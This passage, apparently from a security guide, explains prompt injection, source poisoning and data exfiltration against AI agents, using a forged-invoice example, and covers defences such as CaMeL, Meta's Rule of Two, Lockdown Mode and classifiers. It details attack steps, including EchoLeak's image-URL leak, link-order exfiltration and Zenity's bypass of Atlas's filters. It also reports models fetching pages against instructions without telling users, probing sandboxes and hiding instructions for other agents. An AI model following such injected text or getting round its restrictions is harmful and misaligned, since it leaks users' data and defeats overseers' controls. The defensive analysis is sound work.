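where each *L* measures how strongly a page favours the claim, given the pages already seen. If the three pages are independent and equally strong, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to one, or about 98%. If the second and third are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so their *L* is 1. The odds stay at four to one and the probability at 80%.

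Pages that one attacker has written to look independent are more dangerous than undisguised copies. Suppose that three agreeing, independent pages turn up for 10% of true claims of this kind. At a ratio of 64 to one, honest mistakes would produce three agreeing pages for about 0.16% of false claims. If attackers also plant three pages for just 1% of false claims, that figure rises to about 1.16%. The odds that the claim is true are then 10 to 1.16, a probability of about 90% instead of 98%. Finding more pages wouldn't help much, because an attacker who can write three can easily write ten.

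Gemini 3 Flash seems to handle repeated copies of a fake source better than varied fake sources. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same fake source up to three times, the attack succeeded about as often as with one copy. When they used pages that appeared to come from different kinds of source, it succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. The model gave the added pages extra weight even though the same attackers had written them all.

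Planting more documents may not help the attacker on every system. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports with one planted document and 58.3% with five. With Gemini Deep Research, the rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The effect may depend on the model, since both systems in which extra sources clearly helped the attacker are Google's. But it may also be that one persuasive document was enough to mislead the open-source agents, so adding more made little difference.

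### When another search helps

A further search is most useful when it reaches a source that the attacker doesn't control and whose contents would differ if the claim were false. Suppose an assistant has read three copies of one page about a medical device and puts the probability that the device is genuine at 80%. It then checks an official register that lists 95% of genuine devices and no fake ones, and doesn't find the device. Its absence is 20 times as likely if the device is fake, so the odds that it is genuine fall from 4:1 to 1:5, a probability of about 17%.

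Two experiments suggest that continued research helps when most of the available pages are genuine. Bi and colleagues compared agents that could search repeatedly with the same models limited to one search. Both models tested recommended fake brands less often when they could search repeatedly, with or without the warning. This held even for questions on which both versions had seen the fake pages.

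Zhu and colleagues varied when the planted documents arrived. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents were present from the start, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Agents that saw the documents early had time to find evidence against them.

However, agents rarely look for such evidence. In the shopping test, agents that had seen a fake brand searched for independent information about it and then opened a new genuine page only about 2% of the time. The warning raised this to 17%. Among warned agents that had accepted a fake brand and then found independent evidence, 17 of 23 dropped it, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. Bi and colleagues conclude that such verification rarely leads an agent to correct itself, but their figures suggest that the bigger problem is how rarely it happens.

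A second search can also return the same false source as the first. Zhang and colleagues found that dozens of queries on one topic often returned the same few pages, so an agent that rephrases its question may retrieve the planted text again. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check each finished report, claim by claim, using the same mix of genuine and planted documents. For one model, 62% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when this check was combined with a prompt urging verification, compared with 57% with the prompt alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checking agent had retrieved the misleading documents again and treated them as true.

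The accounts assistant's choice of query therefore matters. A search for the new account number is likely to find only what the fraudster has written, because nobody else has had reason to publish it. The old contact in the payment records is a better lead.

### A false belief without a false statement

The files around an agent can also mislead it, even if it reads no false statement. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was in auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow each command. Rehberger got the agent to download and unpack an archive and then run some ordinary-looking code. That code loaded a file from the archive in place of a standard component, and the file ran the attacker's program. He reported that it worked 80% of the time.

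The software developer Simon Willison at first described this as prompt injection. After a reader pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website, Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack" instead. As in poisoning, the agent acted on a false belief planted by someone else. But this belief was about what the agent's own command would do, and the agent had inferred it from code that would have been harmless in a different folder.

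To detect this attack, the agent would have had to inspect the unpacked files and work out which of them its command would load. Checking facts on the web wouldn't have exposed it. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command.

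## How a misled agent causes harm

An assistant that believes a false notice of new bank details has made a mistake, but the firm loses its $18,400 only if the assistant pays, or if the clerk pays without phoning the supplier.

The damage therefore depends on both what an agent can do and how easily an attacker can mislead it. Suppose hidden instructions in invoices mislead an assistant 1% of the time, and the assistant can make payments itself. Each malicious invoice then costs the firm $184 on average. If a weaker model is misled 5% of the time, but a clerk makes the payments and catches nine out of ten mistakes, the average cost is half as much, $92.

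### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case behind the name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same folder. When a customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

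The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not keep their authority separate. Blocking that file by name would not have solved the problem, because the folder held other sensitive files. He favoured making each request carry its own permission, so that customers could pass on only the access they already had.

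The accounts assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The fraudster can't make payments from the firm's account, but the assistant can, and he uses that power through his hidden passage. Tymshare's programmers could at least find the lines of code that wrote to files, whereas the assistant can go wrong at any sentence it reads.

An agent can become a confused deputy without any hidden text. In June 2026, Willison described how hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link them to a new email address. The hackers had no claim to the accounts, but the assistant could take anyone through account recovery. Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, since the hackers had simply asked for the change.

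An attacker can also mislead an agent with a forged click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Manifold found a way for any browser extension to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude's extension waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click came from a person, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code.

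### The lethal trifecta

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have three capabilities, which Willison (2025) lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent to find the private data and send it to them.

Instead of asking for payment, the fraudster could use the hidden passage in his invoice to tell the assistant to list the firm's other suppliers with their account numbers and include the list in a web request. With that list he could forge many more invoices. The table shows what removing each part of the trifecta would prevent. It assumes the assistant can still make payments unless otherwise stated.

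| Part removed | Theft of the supplier list | Payment to the fraudster | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Prevented | Still possible | Comparing the new account number with the old one |
| Untrusted content | Prevented | Prevented, if the firm's own records are sound | Having the assistant read invoices |
| Ways to send data out | Prevented, if the firm closes every route | Prevented only if the firm also removes the power to pay | Live web searches, queries to the supplier and possibly payments |

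To make the false payment, an agent needs only to read a stranger's text and be able to pay. The trifecta covers only data theft, so an agent that lacks one of its parts can still waste money or delete files. Removing the agent's access to private data even makes the payment fraud harder to catch, because the agent can no longer see the record that would have shown the change of account.

A misled assistant could also leak data through a payment. Bank transfers usually have a reference line that the recipient can read, and the assistant could put another supplier's account number there. Preventing every leak means looking for side channels like this one as well as more obvious routes.

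Willison argues that companies can close these routes in their own products but can't protect users who combine tools themselves. One tool may read a mailbox and another open web pages. Each looks harmless, and only the user sees that together they complete the trifecta. A single tool can complete it too. An official connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes.

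### How reading can leak data

Even a "read-only" assistant, one that can't send emails, change files or make payments, can leak data through the addresses of the web pages it opens. Suppose the hidden passage says that the supplier's website will confirm an account number if the assistant adds the number to the end of a certain address. The assistant finds the old number in the payment records, adds it to the address and requests the page. The server belongs to the fraudster, and its log now contains the number, even if no page comes back.

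A legitimate check can also disclose data. If a lawyer's AI assistant searches for news about two companies that are planning a secret merger, the search provider receives both names in one query. This is a smaller risk than a request to an attacker's own server, because an attacker normally can't see queries to a search engine he doesn't run, but it may still break a promise of confidentiality the lawyer has made.

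How much information a query discloses depends on its wording. An agent that searches for the new account number on the invoice gives the fraudster no new information, since he supplied that number, but searching for the old one discloses the supplier's real account to the search provider and to any site that receives the query.

Anthropic tried to close this route in its Claude chat product by letting the model fetch a page only if the user had typed its exact address or the search tool had returned it. This stopped attackers from getting Claude to write private data into an address. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited this. Paul built a site that told AI assistants to identify their user by browsing an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. Claude followed the links, and the order in which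 it opened them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

Every address in that attack was one the attacker had written in advance. The private data was in the choice between them. With *n* links on each page and *k* pages in a row, the possible paths number

*n*^*k*.

Six pages with 26 links each can distinguish about 309 million six-letter names, and eight pages with ten links each can carry any eight-digit account number. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem on its own. It has since stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages.

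In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a stricter ChatGPT setting meant to limit the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. A flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web code still let specially written content send out chat data, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI has patched the flaw.

### EchoLeak

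EchoLeak is a well-documented example of data leaking through an assistant that could not send email. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*.

1. The attacker emails an employee. He words the instructions as an ordinary request to a colleague, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.
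2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes sensitive details from the files into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removed ordinary outside links from answers, but it missed a format that gives the address separately, below the text.
4. The employee's chat window tries to load the image automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams preview service that was on the approved list. The service fetches the attacker's address, including the stolen details.

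The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment, although someone does have to ask Copilot a question.

Aim Security built a working version of the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May and disclosed it in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said it knew of no use against customers. That statement carries more weight than a lack of complaints would, because Microsoft runs the service and could search its own records for signs of the attack.

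Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. Willison listed 14 products in which researchers had already demonstrated this kind of theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak stands out more because it needed no click and got past several defences in a row.

The fourth step has since worked elsewhere. Willison describes two cases from January 2026 in which researchers sent data out through an approved site. Superhuman's email assistant could load images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, which store whatever a request submits to them. An attacker's email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers, so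 researchers had it upload a user's files there under the attacker's account. A list of approved sites protects data only if outsiders can't collect anything from those sites.

Such a leak may also escape the firm's monitoring. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers emailed hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT Deep Research. The agent searched the inbox and requested a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the AI provider's servers, so software monitoring the user's browser or the company's computers might record nothing. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests.

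### Browsers that act for their users

Under a browser rule called the same-origin policy, code from one site normally can't read a user's email on another, even if both are open at once. An AI agent in the browser works across all the sites with the user's logins. If a page misleads the agent, the page's author can reach accounts that the browser would otherwise have blocked.

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated an attack on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, in *Agentic Browser Security*. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. A user opens a Reddit post and asks Comet to summarise it. One comment contains instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, and Comet follows them. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address. It then starts a new login, which makes Perplexity email a one-time password, and reads the password in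 the user's Gmail. Finally, it posts the address and password as a reply to the comment, which lets the attacker take over the account.

The user had asked only for a summary, which required neither access to Gmail nor permission to post on Reddit. Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete, and by 13 August a second seemed to work. After publication, Brave's researchers found that the problem still wasn't fully fixed. They don't report any attack on real users.

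The security company Zenity chose OpenAI's browser, Atlas, as its target because it had more protection, and presented its results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas*, a user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment planted under the post leads the agent to Zenity's website, which presents a series of tasks as part of the sign-up. Atlas then opens the user's WhatsApp account and sends a phishing message to every contact.

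Zenity had to get past four defences:

- One classifier looked for malicious pages but judged one screenful at a time, so Zenity spread its text over a long page.
- A second looked for injected instructions. It worked best in English, and Zenity wrote in Hebrew.
- A third stopped Atlas from opening sensitive sites unless the user seemed to want that. Zenity tied the WhatsApp step more closely to the newsletter request.
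- Atlas also had instructions to ask before sending a message. The planted text gave the user's consent in advance and described the site as a test.

In a second demonstration, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. The only barrier that held was OpenAI's code, which blocked Atlas from pressing the final purchase button. Zenity then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. Rufus had the customer's authority to buy and treated Atlas's message as coming from the customer, which made it a second confused deputy.

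Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI in January 2026 and says no patch exists, because such a browser is meant to read pages and act on them. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched. But an OpenAI spokesperson said in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* that an update earlier in the year had addressed the issue. Both positions could be true if the update blocked the demonstrated attacks but left the general weakness. OpenAI discontinued Atlas on 9 August but says the same protections cover browsing in its ChatGPT app.

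Vendors responded just as unevenly to other demonstrations. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got six AI browsers and extensions to copy login details, in fact a harmless text file, from a user's code repository by presenting the task as a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, according to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies didn't reply.

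A misled agent can also pass the attack on to others. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the WhatsApp message in the Atlas demonstration invited each contact to sign up for the same newsletter. Håkon Måløy found that instructions hidden in one Word file can make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document it helps to write. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix before Måløy published in July 2026, but Willison reports that no measure yet covers the whole class of attack.

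### Attacks outside demonstrations

Researchers staged the attacks in all these browser and email cases. Confirmed attacks by criminals are much rarer in the public record. The Instagram takeovers are one case, though they involved no hidden instructions. The attack on Cline, a coding agent, is a clearer example of injection, which Willison described in March 2026.

Cline's developers used Claude Code to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could put instructions in a report's title and make the agent install a malicious package. The developers had kept the passwords for publishing new versions away from the agent, but it shared a store of temporary files with the publishing process. An attacker could plant a program in that store, wait for the publishing process to run it, and steal the passwords.

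Khan warned Cline, but Cline didn't act promptly. An anonymous attacker then published an altered version of Cline's product that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, on users' computers. Cline withdrew that version, but the attacker could have installed something far worse. The misled agent had little authority of its own, so a list of its permissions would have made it look safe.

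An agent with internet access can also do harm when no outsider has misled it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests with live internet access and the developers' cybersecurity filters turned off. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 seems to have mistaken a real software project for part of the exercise. It tried to persuade the project's maintainers to accept malicious code and hid instructions for other coding agents in a bug report. The institute found unsanctioned actions in 19 of 122 test runs but knows of no resulting harm.

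Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. However, a skilled attacker's attempts are not a random sample of those 6,000, and Willison still advises against using such a system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

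### Injection text on the public web

Several companies have searched the web for planted instructions. In April 2026, Google reported a scan of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google first searched for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

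Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. Google found a small number that aimed to steal data and several that tried to delete the reader's files. They were mostly simple, and the data theft example it published was a website owner's experiment. Attackers had not widely adopted the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

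The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't state whether it adjusted for snapshot size. A snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain 50% more injections than one of 2 billion even if they were equally common in both. The figure is reasonable evidence of growing interest, but a poor measure of how fast the danger is growing.

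Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar mixture in March 2026. The largest group, 28.6% of its detections, consisted of attempts only to make an AI system produce irrelevant text, and another 14.2% were attempts to destroy data. One page contained instructions to produce the word "cabbage" five million times, and another contained instructions to send $5,000 to the page owner. The most elaborate example was an advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real advertising system.

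Because Unit 42 had little information about which injections succeed, it rated their severity by what the attacker intended. A short comment telling an AI system to delete its database is therefore rated critical, even if no current model would obey it.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, also tests what it found. One site posed as documentation for a Python package. Text positioned off the visible page told AI agents they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the site accepted card and cryptocurrency payments. Zscaler built an agent with a simulated means of payment and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models. The agent paid when run with four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

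The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was given other sources but not the real DeBank page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given no other sources. No model accepted it when Zscaler included the real page, so a reliable outside reference was the best protection in this case.

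These results come from Zscaler's own sandbox, although the company describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency wallet on the first site had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

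The two companies' reports also overlap. Zscaler links the first campaign it describes to a fake running-shoe shop that Unit 42 had already listed in March, so adding up the cases from both reports would count that site twice.

### From pages to victims

A count of pages reveals neither how many agents read them nor what those agents could do. The number of successful attacks is roughly

pages × agent visits per page × share of visits that end in harm.

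The scans estimate only the first of these. Suppose 10,000 obscure pages each get one visit from an agent, and one visit in 1,000 ends in harm. The result is 10 successful attacks. At the same rate, one comment under a popular post that 50,000 agents read would result in 50 successful attacks, but it would add only one page to the count.

Scans also miss many of the places where the attacks in this section began. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, including X, where Zenity planted its comment. It doesn't contain private email either, so neither an attack like EchoLeak nor the invoice in the clerk's inbox would appear in it.

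Better estimates would have to come from the companies that run agents, because they can see what their agents read and did. Until they publish such figures, a low number of known victims is hard to interpret. Attackers may be making few serious attempts, the models may be resisting them, or victims may not have noticed. In an essay that Willison discusses, Johann Rehberger, who found the attack on Claude Code, warns that companies tend to treat the lack of a successful attack as proof of security and gradually stop supervising their agents.

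## Giving an agent partial access

The forged invoice is dangerous because the same assistant reads it, has access to the firm's payment records and can send money. A developer can restrict any of these powers without removing them all. For example, the assistant could run code on a machine with no network, or search stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. Each restriction blocks some attacks but also prevents some checks, and may stop the assistant from finishing jobs it could do before.

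### Running code without a network

A code runner with no network connection can still do any check that depends only on the material supplied, and the check is as strong as it would be online. The accounts assistant could add up the lines of an invoice, test the check digits of the account number, and search a supplied ledger for an earlier invoice with the same reference. A programmer's agent could run the tests that came with a project.

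Malicious code in an offline code runner can't send anything out by itself, but it can alter the files there and print a false result, which the agent then reads like any other tool result. If the agent also has a browser, hidden instructions could make it leak the code's output by putting it in a web address that the agent opens.

The network itself has to enforce the block, because models sometimes work around rules that exist only in their instructions. While monitoring internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that a near-final version had fetched a web page with a command-line tool despite clear instructions not to and hadn't told the user. An earlier version tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, using a method similar to one that another model had exploited in training. The attempt failed because the sandbox didn't have the same weakness.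 Anthropic saw attempts to get round network restrictions or safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

Running code offline doesn't suit tasks that need something new, such as a software package or its current documentation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Developers can compromise by allowing access to a few destinations. The settings for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, pictured in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), let them choose which sites it can contact and what kinds of request it can send. Any open channel can still carry stolen data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where injected instructions can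 make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

### Searching stored or approved pages

Giving an assistant stored copies of web pages prevents it from leaking data through web addresses, because opening a copy sends no request to the site's owner. The assistant can still check anything that was public when the provider made the copy.

Stored pages can contain planted falsehoods and hidden instructions, just as live ones can. An agent limited to stored pages probably won't find a fake supplier website that went up this morning, but it will probably also miss a new warning about that site or the real supplier's recent announcement that it has changed banks.

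A list of approved sites limits who can write what the assistant reads. It works best for sites whose owners control all the content, such as an official company register. On a site with public comments, strangers can still add text that the assistant will read. The list also has to exclude sites where outsiders can collect data, as the attack through Google Forms showed.

A restricted search tool can be worse than no search tool, as was the case for two of the three tools tested with GPT-5.4. A developer who replaces live search with a smaller collection should therefore retest the assistant's accuracy.

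### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode uses stored search and disables some features. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company recommends it for people who handle sensitive data but considers it unnecessary for most users.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting restricts. ChatGPT can browse only stored pages, and its search results may be stale or missing. It can't use deep research or agent mode, download files for analysis, or retrieve images from the web. Code it writes in its Canvas editor can't contact the network. These limits target the last stage of data theft, when the information is sent out.

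Users can still upload files, so the clerk could give ChatGPT the forged invoice and ChatGPT could treat it as genuine. OpenAI acknowledges that instructions hidden in an uploaded file or a stored page can still cause a wrong answer. It also doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent data leaks. Data could leak through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques, and researchers have already found one flaw, since patched. The setting doesn't affect Codex's network access.

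Whether the accounts assistant could still check the payment records depends on the type of account. On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services where that access conflicts with its protections. In larger managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps stay available. OpenAI advises them against letting ChatGPT write to an app if an outsider might see the result, and treats reading from a trusted app as a smaller risk. A firm that follows this advice could let the assistant read the payment records but not send anything.

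### A separate reader

With stored search, the model that has the tools still reads text written by strangers. In April 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the work between two models. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads emails and web pages.

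The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output. It refers to that text by a name, such as `$email-summary-1`, and can tell the application to display the summary to the user. Hidden instructions therefore reach only a model that can't act on them. The assistant can still summarise documents and extract facts from them, so most checks are still possible. But it can't easily change its plan in response to a document's contents. If the summary mentions a second invoice, the privileged model won't look for that invoice, because the mention never reaches it.

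*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper (Debenedetti et al., 2025), identifies a gap in this design. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps and leaves the quarantined model to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so that the assistant follows its plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

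### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. It keeps the two models, but the privileged one writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_email("invoice")
details = ask_reader("Find the supplier, amount and account", email)
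pay(details.supplier, details.amount, details.account)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before anyone opens the email, using only the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools. A conventional program called an interpreter then runs the lines and attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, these labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Here the interpreter labels `email` as coming from an outside sender, and gives `details` the same origin because the reader took them from the email.

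Before the payment goes out, the interpreter checks the request, its values and their labels against a policy, a rule written in advance that allows or denies the request. Suppose the firm's policy permits automatic payments only to account numbers from its own payment records. This number came from the email, so the policy stops the payment and the clerk has to decide whether to send it.

The fraudster's hidden passage reaches the reader at the program's second line. It can make the reader return any account number, but it can't add a fourth line that emails the supplier list to an outsider. If the program contains a choice, such as paying small invoices at once and asking about large ones, the fraudster can use the contents of the invoice to choose which option runs. In a carelessly written program, one of those options may be harmful.

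CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an account number is easier than writing the plan, so the model that reads the emails can be a small one running on the firm's own computer. The company that provides the larger model then never receives the emails' contents.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out everyday tasks, and some of the tool results contain injected instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was far more secure on the benchmark than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. One of those defences limits the available tools, another marks untrusted text, and the third repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

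Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested groups of agents on an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. Those agents used no policies, so the improvement came from fixing the plan in advance. A policy could have stopped further attacks, such as the one that swaps Bob's address.

The remaining weakness is the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent read the database and the coordinating agent summarised the result, and neither changed its plan. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user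 and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so that the labels aren't lost in the handover. The attack success rate fell to 0.0%. Their version completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

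CaMeL's fixed plan can reduce task completion much more when attacks come through the tools themselves. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that place false instructions in a tool's description or error message, such as a fake failure notice recommending a malicious backup tool. Lin and colleagues class CaMeL among the defences that fix their plans in advance. These defences typically completed fewer than 12% of tasks under attack because they couldn't find another route after an error. Lin and colleagues' own system lets an agent consider several routes and checks each against the user's request before acting. It completed more than twice as many tasks, but roughly 8% to 12% of the attacks succeeded.

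Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. If the firm's rule is too loose, the fraudster gets paid, and if it's too strict, the clerk has to approve every invoice. Debenedetti and colleagues list this burden among the system's limitations. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on more AI, but is nervous about any system that makes ordinary users think about security policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

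### Why labels don't make a document true

CaMeL's labels record where a statement came from, but the statement can still be false. Suppose the clerk asks only whether the supplier has changed banks. The reader finds the notice in the invoice, and the assistant answers yes. It makes no payment and sends no outgoing message, so the payment policy never applies. The system has worked as designed, but the clerk has a false answer and may then make the payment by hand.

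The same would happen with the fake fitness tracker described earlier. CaMeL could record that every review came from the open web, but it could not detect that one group wrote them all.

A rule that accepts data from certain sources will also accept false data from them. If the fraudster has broken into the supplier's mailbox, his email will come from the supplier's real address. If a clerk entered the wrong account number in the payment records, CaMeL will treat that number as coming from a trusted source.

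Labels can still help with checking. If an assistant displays "source: the invoice itself" beside the new account number, the clerk can see that nobody has confirmed it. CaMeL could also enforce a rule that a new number needs support from a source other than the email it came from. But the firm has to choose that second source and judge whether the fraudster could have written it too.

### Meta's Rule of Two

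Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to validate them. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. However, property C also covers actions such as payments, which the trifecta leaves out.

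The accounts assistant has all three properties. The firm could remove A by accepting invoices only from trusted senders, but that would fail if the fraudster were using the supplier's real mailbox. Removing B would cut the assistant off from the payment records, which provide the most useful check. The best choice is probably to restrict C. The assistant would read the invoice, compare it with the records and prepare the payment for a clerk to approve.

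Meta's examples each limit a different part of an agent's access. A travel assistant can search the web and see a customer's private details, but it needs confirmation before booking and can't open web addresses it has made up. A research assistant can contact any site, but it runs in a browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent can change important systems, but it reads only material by authors the company has vetted.

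An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. Meta suggests that it could first browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The accounts assistant could look up the supplier's website in the first stage and compare what it found with the payment records in the second. Anything false it read on the web would still be in its context, although it could no longer send the records to anyone.

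Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent less severe effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. That limit is serious for the firm because an assistant that can't make payments may still falsely tell the clerk that it has verified the new account, which makes the approval much less useful.

### Probes and auto mode

Other safeguards leave an agent's access open and check what it reads and does. Anthropic uses probes that scan tool results before the model acts on them. If a web page seems to contain an injection, Claude Code adds a warning to the text the model is about to read. Its auto mode adds a classifier, a second model that judges risky actions before they run. Reading a file needs no review, but running a shell command or fetching a web page usually does.

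The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the tool results so that instructions hidden in them can't reach the classifier directly. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those cases. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

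Removing the tool results also removes evidence. If the clerk writes "pay this invoice" and the agent requests a payment to the fraudster's account, the request and the action seem to match. A classifier of this kind would see neither the invoice nor the old account number, so it couldn't tell that the number had changed. Anthropic acknowledges the general limitation that the classifier often can't tell whether an agent found a detail in a legitimate result or invented it.

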